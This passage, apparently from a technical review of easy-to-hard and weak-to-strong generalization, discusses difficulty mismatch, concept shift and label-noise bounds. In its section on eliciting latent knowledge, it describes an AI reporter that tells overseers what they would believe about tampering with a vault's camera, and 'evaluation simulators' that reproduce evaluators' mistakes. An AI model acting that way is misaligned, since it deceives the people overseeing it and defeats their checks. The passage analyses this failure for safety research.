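Hase and colleagues found that training on easy problems was nearly as good as training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues found that its benefits fade. One likely reason for the difference is that people and models find different questions hard. When Kordi and colleagues compared human measures of difficulty with their own, most correlations were below 0.3. The highest were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. Neither measure was reliable on other datasets. The correlation was −0.08 for the number of steps in MATH and −0.28 for answer length in MMLU-Pro.

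The hardest bin included a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when it is pushed in the direction it is already moving. Models with 70 billion parameters or more got it wrong. A college question about classifying an enzyme was in the easiest bin.

As a rough calculation, suppose that human and model difficulty are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.3. The easiest and hardest 30 percent of questions by human difficulty, the cutoffs that Hase and colleagues used for some of their measures, then differ by 2.3 standard deviations in human difficulty but only 0.7 in model difficulty. The easiest and hardest tenths by model difficulty differ by 3.5 standard deviations on that measure, five times as much. A student trained on questions that are easy for people therefore also trains on many that are hard for models, and the gap in difficulty between its training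 and test questions is smaller than it seems.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with their model-based measure. But they used a smaller gap, and their score compares easy training with hard training, whereas Kordi and colleagues compare easy training with no training. Easy training can recover most of the benefit of hard training even if that benefit is small. On ARC, where no bin helped Kordi and colleagues' models much, the share recovered would mean very little.

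Newer studies also find that difficulty for people differs from difficulty for models. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), average model accuracy on French trivia fell from 60 percent on beginner questions to 48 percent on expert ones. But on topics the models didn't know, they scored near chance even on beginner questions, while the accuracy of five French speakers declined gradually from beginner to expert questions. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) tested models on tasks designed for children. Within each task, an item's difficulty for people was only weakly related to its difficulty for models. For example, people found it easier to mentally rotate flat shapes, while models did better with three-dimensional ones.

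A weak correlation between how hard problems are for people and for models helps the developer, because some of the problems that people can label correctly are then hard for the student, and training on them reduces how far it must generalize. This advantage may shrink if the problems that are hard for models become more like those that are hard for people. In *LEVANTE-bench*, agreement between models and people was slightly higher for larger models.

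### Reinforcement learning on easy tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and gets a reward if it succeeds. Training on easy tasks has done better in recent experiments with this method. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models in five simulated environments: an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a household and a grid world. They divided the tasks into easy and hard by how often the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded. The table gives that model's scores on hard tasks, in percent, and the last column applies Hase and colleagues' formula to them.

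| Environment | Before training | After easy tasks | After hard tasks | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 94 |
| Search engine | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 64 |
| Crafting game | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 76 |
| Household | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 93 |
| Grid world | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 94 |

A 3-billion-parameter model recovered 81 to 118 percent. In the crafting game and the grid world, it did better on hard tasks when trained on easy ones than when trained on hard ones.

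The mismatch between human and model difficulty can't explain these results. A more likely reason is that the models first had to learn how each environment works, such as which commands it accepts, and could learn this just as well from easy tasks as from hard ones. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model in one environment and tested it in the other four, its average score changed by only −3 to +7 points.

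When problems span more than two levels of difficulty, the benefit again shrinks as the gap between training and test difficulty grows. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), a model trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with one turn solved 33 percent of two-turn scrambles but only 12 percent of five-turn ones. After training on three-turn scrambles, it solved 45 percent of the five-turn ones. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After training on puzzles with three or four numbers, a small model given 32 attempts per puzzle solved nearly 70 percent of five-number puzzles and about 40 percent of six-number ones.

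Hard problems helped more in other experiments. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) finds that problems a model rarely solves contribute most to its improvement under GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so the model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves. Problems it never solves may explain why Sun and colleagues found that easy problems helped more. Their model solved 12.2 percent of hard problems before reinforcement learning, 14.1 percent after practicing on easy problems and 9.2 percent after practicing on hard ones, even though the rewards for the hard ones were based on correct answers.

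Difficulty matters much less when a stronger model guides the student model word by word. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) had student models write their own solutions, while a stronger model scored each word by how likely it would have been to write that word itself. Training on grade-school problems gave more than 80 percent of the improvement from training on a broad mix. Problems that the stronger model never solved were as useful as those it always solved. But people cannot give this kind of guidance to a system that is better at the task than they are.

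### When correct labels are not enough

The answers in these experiments are correct at every difficulty level, so a shift in the labeling rule cannot explain a student's failure on hard problems. Kordi and colleagues checked whether wrong answer keys made some questions look hard. They found five mislabeled questions in the hardest bin of GSM8K, less than 4 percent of that bin, and no systematic mislabeling in the other datasets.

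*Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides an even cleaner test. It uses math word problems that a program generates by fixed rules, with 2 to 20 arithmetic operations each. The correct answer follows the same rules at every length, so moving from easy problems to harder ones is covariate shift without concept shift. Fine-tuning on fairly easy problems improved the model on easy tests but made it worse on harder ones than it had been before.

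Training on a small number of very hard problems made the model worse at every difficulty level. Liu and colleagues describe two gaps that add up. The first, between the training examples and new problems of the same difficulty, stays small when the training data is easy. The second, between those new problems and the harder ones in the test, stays small when the training data is hard. More data shrinks the first gap, so the best difficulty for training rises with the size of the dataset.

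Sometimes the student lacks a skill that easy problems don't require. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models practiced basic skills on one-dimensional data and then had to organize points in a plane. This required splitting the points along a chosen dimension, which the models had never practiced, and the earlier training helped little. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of three to five small algebra problems. Reinforcement learning on these chains improved models that had already seen chains of two but not models that had seen only single problems, although the latter could solve the individual parts.

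A student can also fail when the same kind of problem is written in a different form. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) trained models on scheduling problems written as graphs or computer code. The same procedure solves these problems in ordinary English, but the models did not reliably apply it there.

In all these cases, the labels on the easy problems were already correct, so improving them would not have helped. The developer has to train the student on problems closer to the hard ones, and for most subjects that means finding someone to label them.

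## The view that supervisors label hard problems by a different rule

A developer can pay people to label harder problems, but the labels then record what those people believe. A teacher grading a forty-page proof, for example, may apply the wrong standard. On this view, supervision involves concept shift between the supervisor's rule g and the true rule f. Some researchers also argue that g can cause harm even when the developer trains only on easy problems, where g and f agree.

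### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes this argument with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. An AI model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, but the video still looks good. To predict that video, the model presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The developer therefore adds a "reporter", a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

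The developer can't label the complicated cases reliably, so the reporter trains on simple ones, in which people can follow everything that happens. Two very different reporters fit these labels:

- The direct translator takes what the prediction model has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that answer.

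In the simple cases people reach the right conclusion, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. When a convincing fake sits on the pedestal, the direct translator follows f, as far as the prediction model's information allows, and answers "no", while the human simulator follows g and answers "yes".

Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator. If people repeatedly misjudge some kind of case, the simulator reproduces the mistake and gets a lower loss than the translator, which is penalized for answering correctly. By Christiano and colleagues' rough calculation, a developer who needs 10,000 examples must keep the error rate well below one in 10,000, and one who needs a billion may have to keep it to about one in a billion. They think careful labeling might achieve this. For example, the developer could penalize only answers that people are confident are wrong,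 and recheck the few examples that influence the reporter most. They consider it a more basic problem that the two reporters can have equal loss even when every label is correct.

Favoring simplicity in training does not necessarily favor the translator, because the simulator can be simpler. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Suppose people see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid, and think in terms of moving objects, while the prediction model tracks every cell. The translator needs the exact cell pattern of each object, and this description grows with the number of cells. The simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is simpler and may also take less computation.

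With better labels, a reporter that imitates people would fail only on harder cases, but the labels don't necessarily eliminate those failures. Someone could plan a break-in that fools other people and then label the case truthfully. This would penalize a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates the best reasoning possible with human concepts. The second reporter would fail only on tampering that relies on something no person understands, such as an unknown physical effect in the camera's memory chips.

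The argument shows that this can happen, but not how often. Christiano and colleagues look for a single plausible case in which a training method fails, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter the training would find. One proposed remedy, discussed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to look for similarities between the reporter and another model known to predict human behavior.

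Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the argument into two theorems. They call a student robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every distribution considered. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, a student must reproduce them to earn the highest reward. Every robustly capable student is therefore an "evaluation simulator", meaning it gives the answers the evaluator believes.

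The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but some elsewhere. The paper's example is an engineer who labels code correctly in training but would miss subtle faults in code designed to hide them. If the training method does not favor one robustly capable student over another, it may produce the evaluation simulator.

The result depends heavily on this indifference. Real training methods favor some students over others because of the network's design and what it learned earlier, and the theorem does not determine which student they favor. The first theorem is also less worrying if the student is too limited to learn the mistakes. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the student and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which excludes cases where the student's concepts have no human equivalent.

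### Where the concept shift is

No one can tell from the supervisor's labels on easy problems that g and f differ. Suppose a teacher has time to read only the first ten pages of any proof, and accepts the proof if those pages contain no flawed step. The true rule accepts a proof only if it has no flawed step anywhere. The two rules agree on every proof of up to ten pages, but the teacher accepts a forty-page proof whose only flaw is on page 30.

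If x contains the whole problem, g is a single function of x, even though the teacher may seem to use one rule for short proofs and another for long ones. Length is part of x, so this would still be true if the teacher read short proofs carefully and tossed a coin for long ones.

Let p_easy(x) and p_hard(x) again be the distributions of easy and hard problems. The supervisor's labels on the two sets then follow

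p_easy(x) × P(g(x) = y) and p_hard(x) × P(g(x) = y).

Moving from the supervisor's labels on easy problems to the same supervisor's labels on hard problems changes only the distribution of problems, so it is covariate shift with respect to g. The concept shift is between g and f on the hard problems.

| Training labels | Labels to predict | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's, on short proofs | Teacher's, on long proofs | Covariate shift, with rule g |
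| Correct, on short proofs | Correct, on long proofs | Covariate shift, with rule f |
| Teacher's, on long proofs | Correct, on long proofs | Concept shift between g and f |

The teacher labels every short proof correctly, so the training data in the top two rows are identical and fit g and f equally well. The objection that the impossibility theorems rely on contrived rules is much weaker here, because g is the rule that produced the labels.

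The labeling rule can differ between easy and hard problems if different supervisors label the two sets. If the teacher grades the homework and graduate students grade the research proofs, the chance of each label given the proof may differ between the two sets, because x doesn't include who graded it. The same can happen if one teacher grades everything but has more time or better tools for some of it.

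Concept shift can also appear if the student's features omit what makes a problem hard. Suppose the features record only whether a proof contains a flawed step, not the proof's length or the flaw's location. The teacher rejects every flawed short proof. In a forty-page proof, the teacher checks only ten pages, so if the proof has one flaw, equally likely to be on any page, the teacher rejects it with probability 10/40. Given the student's features, the probability that a flawed proof is rejected therefore falls from 1 to 0.25, although the teacher's rule has not changed.

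*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which this makes learning impossible. The training problems are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is "yes" above −1/2. The problems in use are numbers between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is "yes" below 3/2. The single rule "yes between −1/2 and 3/2" is correct on both sets.

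If the developer now adds 1 to each training problem and subtracts 1 from each problem in use, both sets run from 0 to 1. The answer is then "yes" above 1/2 in training and "yes" below 1/2 in use, so the transformation has turned covariate shift into concept shift. Any answer a student gives at a point is right for one set and wrong for the other, so the student's two error rates add up to 1.

This matters in practice because a common way to handle covariate shift is to train the student on features that look the same in both sets. Zhao and colleagues tested such a method on images of digits from different collections. Accuracy on the new collection rose quickly at first, then gradually fell while training accuracy kept rising. When the two sets are easy and hard problems, removing information about difficulty from the features may similarly remove information the student needs to predict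 the labels.

### What imitating the supervisor guarantees

Suppose the supervisor labels the hard problems too, and the trained student disagrees with the supervisor on at most a share e of them. Wherever the student is wrong, either it disagrees with the supervisor or the supervisor is wrong as well. Therefore

student's error ≤ e + supervisor's error.

The same reasoning with the roles exchanged gives

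supervisor's error ≤ e + student's error.

The student's true error is therefore within e of the supervisor's. This follows from the triangle inequality, by which the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Here the three points are the student's rule, g, and f, and the distance between two rules is the share of problems on which they disagree.

In the example of the 300 questions, the supervisor gets 60 of the 100 hard ones wrong. Since these are yes/no questions, a student that disagrees with the supervisor on one either corrects a mistake or makes a new one. A student that disagrees on 10 hard questions therefore gets between 50 and 70 of the hard ones wrong. To make only two mistakes on them, as the supervisor does on the easy questions, it would have to disagree on at least 58. The supervisor makes 82 mistakes over all 300 questions, so a student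 that disagrees on 15 questions (5 percent) makes between 67 and 97.

More labels usually make a student better at imitating the supervisor, at least if it can represent g. On the hard questions, the best way to predict the labels is to share the supervisor's false belief, so the student's error approaches 60 percent. The inequality also applies to the medium questions, but there the best way to predict the labels is to know the truth. Each label is independently correct with probability 0.8, so a student that knows all the answers disagrees with about 20 of the 100 labels. No student can be expected to match new labels better than that, because a wrong answer matches only 20 percent of the time.

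A student can become more accurate than its supervisor only by disagreeing with it, but it ends up less accurate if it introduces more mistakes than it corrects. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites a related result by Charikar and colleagues, who characterize the gain from weak-to-strong training in terms of the misfit between the rules the student can learn and the weak supervisor's labels.

The inequality also applies to two supervisors. If they disagree on a share d of the hard problems, their error rates add up to at least d, so at least one of them is wrong on d/2 or more. Comparing their labels can therefore detect some concept shift without correct labels, but it doesn't identify which supervisor is wrong, and it detects nothing if they share a misconception.

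*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* uses several weak models as supervisors. Its method, RAVEN, learns how much weight to give each one while it trains the student. More accurate supervisors received higher weights, and on problems from a new distribution the method did over 30 percent better than the alternatives. Such a method depends on at least some supervisors labeling by a rule close to f.

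A student's earlier knowledge doesn't necessarily correct the bias in weak labels. In the model of Somerstep and colleagues, a hidden "concept" determines how a question leads to an answer. The student's earlier data and the target task involve the same concepts in different proportions, and the weak labels are biased within each concept. A student that fits the earlier data and the weak labels together has an error that doesn't shrink to zero as the number of examples grows.

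Somerstep and colleagues also analyze label refinement, in which the student sees some weak labels as examples and then writes its own label for each question. The examples help the student infer which concept applies, but only imperfectly, so the new labels don't generally match the correct ones either. They construct another procedure that converges to the correct answers, but describe it as idealized and perhaps impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

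### Bounds with a term for the labeling rules

Chen and Xia start from a bound by Zhao and colleagues, which adds the error in training, the distance between the two sets of problems and the average difference between the labeling rules. Here the error in training is the student's disagreement with g, and the last term is the average of |g(x) − f(x)| over whichever set gives the smaller value. For yes/no rules, the distance equals half the divergence in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. Unlike the λ in that bound, the last term here depends only on the problems, g and f, not on which rules the student can learn.

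If the supervisor labels hard problems in the same mix as those in use, the distance is zero, the last term is the supervisor's error rate (0.6 in the example), and the bound reduces to the triangle inequality. If the supervisor labels only the easy questions, the last term can be averaged over those instead, which makes it only 0.02. But if the easy questions are all geometric series and the student could learn either the true rule or the false belief, the distance is at least 0.6, as before. The bound therefore allows at least 60 percent error in both set-ups, but this error counts as concept shift in the first and covariate shift in the second.

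The example of Zhao and colleagues shows why the last term is undetermined when the two sets of problems don't overlap. Before the transformation, the training rule is "yes above −1/2" and the rule in use is "yes below 3/2". If each rule applies to the whole line, they disagree on half of the problems and the term is 1/2. But the single rule "yes between −1/2 and 3/2" also fits all the labels in both sets, and with this rule the term is zero. Chen and Xia compared their bound with this older one on synthetic tasks, where they knew both rules everywhere.

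Their bound uses their pairing of training problems with nearby problems in use:

error in use ≤ error in training + L_h L′ S_cov + L S_con.

S_cov is the average distance within pairs plus the entropy term, and S_con is the average difference between the labels within pairs. L_h limits how fast the student's output changes with the problem, L limits how fast the loss changes with the label, and L′ limits how fast the loss changes with the student's output. The bound holds because replacing each training problem with its partner changes both the problem and the label. The change in the problem raises the loss by at most L_h L′ times the distance, and the change in the label raises it by at most L times the difference between the labels.

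Chen and Xia tested this on data from a competition to predict how much heat mutated enzymes can withstand. They trained a network on 60 enzyme families and computed the bound for each of 120 others. The bound was mostly slightly above the actual error. They attribute the poor predictions for new families to a large concept shift.

Estimating S_con requires correct labels from use. A developer who fills in the supervisor's labels for the hard problems compares g with itself and learns nothing about f. The developer needs anchors, which are problems whose correct answers are known independently of the supervisor, for example from a formal proof or a later experiment.

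The developer doesn't need many anchors to estimate the supervisor's average error. With 400 randomly chosen hard problems and a true error rate of 60 percent, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/400), or about 2.4 percentage points. But the hard problems that have independent answers are rarely a random sample, and the developer can't tell from an average which other labels are wrong.

### Supervision drift in gene-expression data

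*Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* measures supervision drift in a biological experiment. With c and c′ for two contexts, the paper's formal definition is

P(y | x, c) ≠ P(y | x, c′).

The data come from human cells with CRISPR-Cas13d, a tool that reduces the amount of chosen RNA molecules. The researchers had no direct measure of how well the tool worked, so they gave each of about 252,000 RNA transcripts a substitute label. They computed these labels once, from the difference between day 7 and day 2 in the HEK293FT cell line, and used them throughout. The inputs were each transcript's measured abundance in a given cell line on a given day.

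The table shows results for ridge regression, a linear method. R² is the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain, and a negative value means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average. Rank correlation measures how well the predictions put the transcripts in the right order. For the last two columns, the researchers recomputed the labels so that no test transcript contributed to its own label.

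| Training and test data | R² | Rank correlation | R², recomputed labels | Rank correlation, recomputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEK293FT day 2, tested on the same | 0.356 | 0.442 | 0.051 | 0.205 |
| K562 (another cell line) day 2, tested on HEK293FT day 2 | 0.331 | 0.399 | −0.227 | −0.205 |
| HEK293FT day 2, tested on day 7 | −0.145 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.064 |

With the original labels, predictions transferred fairly well between cell lines but not from day 2 to day 7. Two nonlinear methods also failed to transfer between those days. In HEK293FT cells, the rank correlation between a transcript's abundance and its label went from −0.468 on day 2 to −0.001 on day 7. The paper concludes that the relation between inputs and labels had changed, and that neither simple covariate shift nor a lack of model capacity explains the failure.

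This is drift by the paper's definition, but no supervisor changed their rule. Each transcript kept the same label in every context, and only its measured abundance changed. The shift appeared because x left out the transcript's identity. If x had included it, a single function would have given all the labels.

The time effect may also have other causes. The label subtracts the day 2 measurement, which tends to make day 2 abundance correlate negatively with the label regardless of the biology. The laboratory also sequenced messenger RNA on day 2 but total RNA on day 7, with about a seventh as many reads on day 7. With the recomputed labels, transfer between cell lines failed too, so the contrast between transfer across cell lines and transfer across time disappears, although the paper describes the overall pattern as unchanged. The study covers one task and three contexts, gives no margins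 of error, and can't measure the distance between g and f because the tool's true effect is unknown.

The paper recommends comparing the correlations between features and labels across contexts before using a model. This could reveal a change of supervisor or measurement method, but it would not reveal the supervisor's false belief about infinite series, because the supervisor applies that belief to both easy and hard questions.

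## Transfer when the supervisor is still right more often than wrong

By the triangle inequality, a student that closely matches the supervisor's labels has about the same error rate as the supervisor. A developer who knows something about the supervisor's errors can often give a stronger guarantee. On the medium questions of the earlier example, the student best predicts the supervisor's labels by giving the correct answers. Cai and Wei's posterior drift model generalizes this case. It assumes that the supervisor is never more likely to be wrong than right, and shows how much the supervisor's labels then help.

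### Labels that weaken as questions get harder

In the model, a supervisor provides many yes/no labels and an expert provides a few better ones. As before, η_P(x) and η_Q(x) are the probabilities that the supervisor and the expert, respectively, say "yes" to problem x. The expert's answer to a problem can vary too, so the correct answer f(x) is the one the expert is more likely to give. Each problem is a list of d numbers, and η_Q changes gradually between neighboring problems.

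The distance of a probability from one half measures how strongly a labeler leans toward one answer. Under the same-side condition, the supervisor never leans away from the expert's answer. The supervisor could still have no lean at all, so Cai and Wei add a minimum:

|η_P(x) − 1/2| ≥ C |η_Q(x) − 1/2|^γ,

where C is a positive constant and γ is the relative signal exponent. A larger γ lets the supervisor's labels weaken faster as the expert becomes less certain. Take γ = 2 and C = 2. On a question that the expert gets right 90 percent of the time, the expert's lean is 0.4, so the supervisor's must be at least 2 × 0.4² = 0.32, which means being right at least 82 percent of the time. If the expert is right only 60 percent of the time, the supervisor can be right as little as 52 percent of the time.

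Cai and Wei argue that a question one crowd answers well is usually easier for other crowds too. This is plausible for labeling photographs, but their assumption lets the supervisor's labels become very weak only where the expert also hesitates. A long proof may be obvious to a specialist and baffling to a schoolteacher. A specialist who is always right has a lean of 1/2, so the teacher's lean must be at least C/2^γ. With γ = 2 and C = 0.4, that minimum is 0.1, which means the teacher must be right at least 60 percent of the time on every such proof, however long it is.

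### What a million labels are worth

Suppose a learner classifies a problem by averaging the labels on all problems within distance r. If n problems are spread evenly, about n r^d of them are that close, and the random error of the average is about 1/√(n r^d). Over this distance η_Q can change by about r^β, where β, between 0 and 1, measures its smoothness. The neighbors therefore reliably share the problem's correct answer only if the expert's lean is at least about r^β. The supervisor's lean is then at least about r^(γβ). To detect these leans above the random error, the learner needs about

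r^−(2β+d) expert labels, or r^−(2γβ+d) supervisor labels.

Choosing the same r for both shows that n_P supervisor labels do the work of about

n_P^((2β+d)/(2γβ+d))

expert labels. Cai and Wei call this the effective sample size. Unlike the effective sample size in importance weighting, it converts labels of one quality into labels of another.

With β = 1, d = 2 and γ = 2, the exponent is 4/6, so one million supervisor labels are about as useful as 10,000 expert labels. At r = 0.1, about 10,000 of the million problems are close enough, and the average of their labels has a random error of about 0.01, which matches the supervisor's lean of 0.1². With 10,000 expert labels, about 100 are close enough, and their average has a random error of about 0.1, which matches the expert's lean.

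Cai and Wei prove that the best possible learner, in the worst case that the model allows, has

excess error ≍ (n_P^((2β+d)/(2γβ+d)) + n_Q)^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

The excess error is the error beyond that of always giving the correct answer f(x), n_Q is the number of expert labels, and ≍ means equal up to constant factors. The exponent α describes how rare borderline problems are, in that the share of problems on which the expert's lean is below t is at most proportional to t^α.

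The table uses β = 1, d = 2 and α = 1. For the supervisor's reliability, it sets C = 2^(γ−1), so that the supervisor is certain whenever the expert is. The last column assumes the developer has no expert labels.

| γ | Supervisor's minimum reliability where the expert's is 90, 70 and 60 percent | One million supervisor labels are worth about | Increase in supervisor labels that halves the excess error |
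|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90, 70 and 60 percent | 1,000,000 expert labels | 4 times |
| 2 | 82, 58 and 52 percent | 10,000 expert labels | 8 times |
| 3 | 76, 53 and 50.4 percent | 1,000 expert labels | 16 times |

The rate adds the two terms together, so a million supervisor labels worth 10,000 expert labels make little difference to a developer who already has 100,000 expert labels. If γ is below 1, a supervisor label is worth more than an expert label, because the supervisor can be more decisive than the expert on borderline problems.

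The rates become slow when problems have many dimensions. With d = 20 and γ = 2, a million supervisor labels are equivalent to about 316,000 expert labels, but halving the excess error takes 4,096 times as many supervisor labels. A language model's inputs have far more than 20 dimensions, so the theory is useful for a language model student only if earlier training has reduced the problems to a few relevant features.

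### A weighted vote among neighbors

Cai and Wei achieve the best rate with a nearest-neighbor method. For each new problem, it finds the closest problems from each source, takes a weighted average of their labels, and answers "yes" if the average exceeds one half. All labels from the same source get the same weight, which is proportional to the lean we can expect from that source. With a million supervisor labels, 10,000 expert labels and the γ = 2 values above, the method averages about 7,070 supervisor labels and 70 expert labels, and gives each expert label about 12 times as much weight as a supervisor label.

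These formulas require β and γ, which a developer rarely knows. An adaptive version starts with the nearest labeled problem and adds others one at a time. At each step it chooses the weights that maximize the average's distance from one half relative to its random error, and it stops when this ratio passes a fixed threshold. Working without β and γ weakens the guarantee by only a logarithmic factor in the number of labels.

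Cai and Wei tested the adaptive method on telling farms from forests in satellite data. They had 50 expert labels and between 25 and 800 labels from a public mapping project. The adaptive method was consistently more accurate than a similar one that treated all labels alike, especially with 100 to 400 public labels. But the test set had only 166 examples, so small differences could be due to chance.

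Liu, Li and Shang (2020), in *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model*, also account for how smoothly the supervisor's probabilities vary. Here β_P is the smoothness of η_P and β_Q is that of η_Q. If β_P is greater than γβ_Q, the excess error falls faster as supervisor labels are added than Cai and Wei's rate implies. With γ = 2, β_Q = 1/4, d = 2 and α = 1, halving the excess error takes 64 times as many supervisor labels under Cai and Wei's rate, but only 16 times as many if β_P = 1. When β_P is at most γβ_Q, as in all three rows of the table, the extra smoothness doesn't improve the rate. Liu and colleagues also simplify the search for neighbors, which nearly halves the number of steps when the two sources are equally large.

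### More accurate than the supervisor

The rate goes to zero even when n_Q is zero, so a student can approach the truth from the supervisor's labels alone. Suppose the supervisor has a 52 percent chance of being right on each of 10,000 similar questions with the same answer, and the errors are independent. The share of correct labels will be about 52 percent, with a standard error of half a percentage point, so the majority label will be wrong only about 3 times in 100,000. One label per question is enough because the student pools labels across similar questions.

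Cai and Wei's smoothness assumption doesn't suit questions with certain answers, because η_Q would jump between 0 and 1 at the boundary. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, cover this case and allow more than two possible answers. For certain answers, their condition requires the correct answer to be the supervisor's most likely label on every problem. With ten possible answers, almost 90 percent of the labels can then be wrong.

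They also bound the student's error using how often it disagrees with the supervisor's labels. On the medium questions, the student has a 0.2 chance of disagreeing with a new label when it is right and a 0.8 chance when it is wrong. A student that disagrees with 23 percent of new labels is therefore wrong on (0.23 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), or 5 percent, of the questions. The triangle inequality would allow anything from 3 to 43 percent.

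Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on photographs of ten kinds of objects, using human labels of which 40 percent were wrong. The classifier used image features that another model, DINOv2, had learned without labels, and it reached 95.7 percent accuracy. A large network trained from scratch did worse as the share of wrong labels grew, because it fitted the errors too. Zhu and colleagues estimated that the most likely human label was wrong on at most 4 percent of the photographs. But people can usually recognize the objects in photographs, so the result is weak evidence about problems beyond their ability.

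### Supervisors who lean the wrong way

The same-side condition fails on 60 of the hard questions about infinite series, where more labels only repeat the supervisor's mistake. With a million labels and d = 2, Cai and Wei's adaptive method needs 277 supervisor labels to settle an answer if the labels are unanimous, but about 6,900 if they split 60 to 40. The method would therefore settle fastest on questions where supervisors share a misconception, and a few expert labels nearby would not overturn the result.

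Zhu and colleagues show that if the supervisor is more likely to be wrong than right on a share ε of yes/no problems, no method that uses only the supervisor's labels can guarantee an excess error below ε/2, however many labels it has. Across the 300 questions, ε is 60/300, so the best possible guarantee is an excess error of at most 10 percent. Training on the labels as if they were correct guarantees at most 20 percent with unlimited labels.

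Even a small share of wrong-side problems can make extra supervisor labels nearly worthless. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, study problems spread evenly through a ball, with a flat boundary through the center between "yes" and "no". The supervisor's boundary is tilted. Let s be the strength of the supervisor's signal in the correct direction and τ its strength at right angles to that direction. Up to constants, m supervisor labels are then worth

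s² / (1/m + τ²)

correct labels. With s = 1 and τ = 0.1, the tilt is about 6 degrees, and the supervisor leans the wrong way on about 3 percent of problems. A million labels are then worth only about 100 correct ones, and infinitely many would be worth no more. Additional labels locate the supervisor's boundary more precisely but don't reveal the tilt.

Anchors can sometimes repair the problem. *Adaptive transfer learning* (Reeve, Cannings and Samworth, 2021) gives the example of medical records that list a person as at risk only if doctors have tested that person. Suppose doctors test 30 percent of the people at risk, regardless of their other characteristics. Someone with an 80 percent chance of being at risk then has only a 24 percent chance of being listed as at risk, which breaks the same-side condition. But the records still rank people correctly, and the right cutoff is 15 percent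 instead of 50. Testing a small random sample of people can reveal this cutoff. The paper's method lets the cutoff differ between groups, but learning is slower than under Cai and Wei's condition. The method wouldn't help with the infinite series, because a supervisor who always says "yes" provides no ranking.

*Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* (Wang and Ning, 2025) instead assumes that a simple change, such as a shift or rotation, turns the supervisor's boundary approximately into the true one. A change with only a few parameters can be estimated from a modest number of expert labels. The method sets aside half of the expert labels to choose among the adjusted rule, the supervisor's original rule and a rule learned from expert labels alone.

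The posterior drift model also assumes that both sources cover the same range of problems and that no part of the range is very rare in either. Liu and colleagues note that they could relax this assumption slightly, but every problem that comes up in use must still fall within the range the supervisor labels. If a developer collects labels only on easy problems, the model's guarantees do not extend to hard ones, even if the supervisor would have met the same-side condition there.

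### Knowing who gave the label

A developer often has labels from many people whose most likely answers to the same problem differ. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) treat each person as a "domain" with its own labeling rule. They compare a student that sees only the problem with one that also gets information about the person, such as age or home region.

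Suppose two equally large groups of graders give opposite answers on 40 percent of essays, and each group gives its usual answer 90 percent of the time. On the disputed essays, a student that knows which group a grader belongs to can predict 90 percent of the labels, while one that doesn't can predict only half. Knowing the group raises overall accuracy by 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in general, such information raises accuracy by at least mδ/2. Here m is the smallest gap in probability between the best and second-best answers once the student has the information, and δ is the chance that the best answers differ between two people drawn at random for the same problem. In this example, the minimum gain is 0.8 × 0.2/2, or 8 points.

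Researchers trained a language model on 59,235 sentences that 1,481 people had rated from very negative to very positive. On new sentences, the model predicted 49.1 percent of the ratings correctly without information about the raters and 90.5 percent with it. Another method that used the raters' profiles reached only 54.2 percent, so the gain depends heavily on how the model uses the information. With product reviews, adding other reviews by the same person raised accuracy only from 72.2 to 73.4 percent.

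The gain disappears if one rule is best for every domain. Zhu and colleagues mention one such case, in which the domains contain entirely different problems, so the domain can be identified from the problem itself. Easy and hard problems labeled by one supervisor also fit this case, since the difficulty is already part of x.

Information about who gave each label can help when different people label the same problems. But the rating experiment counted a prediction as correct if it matched the rater's own label, so it measured how well the student learned each person's g. To get f from such a student, the developer must know whose labels to ask it to predict, and the training data must include labels from someone who is usually right about hard problems.

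## Supervisors with false beliefs about hard cases

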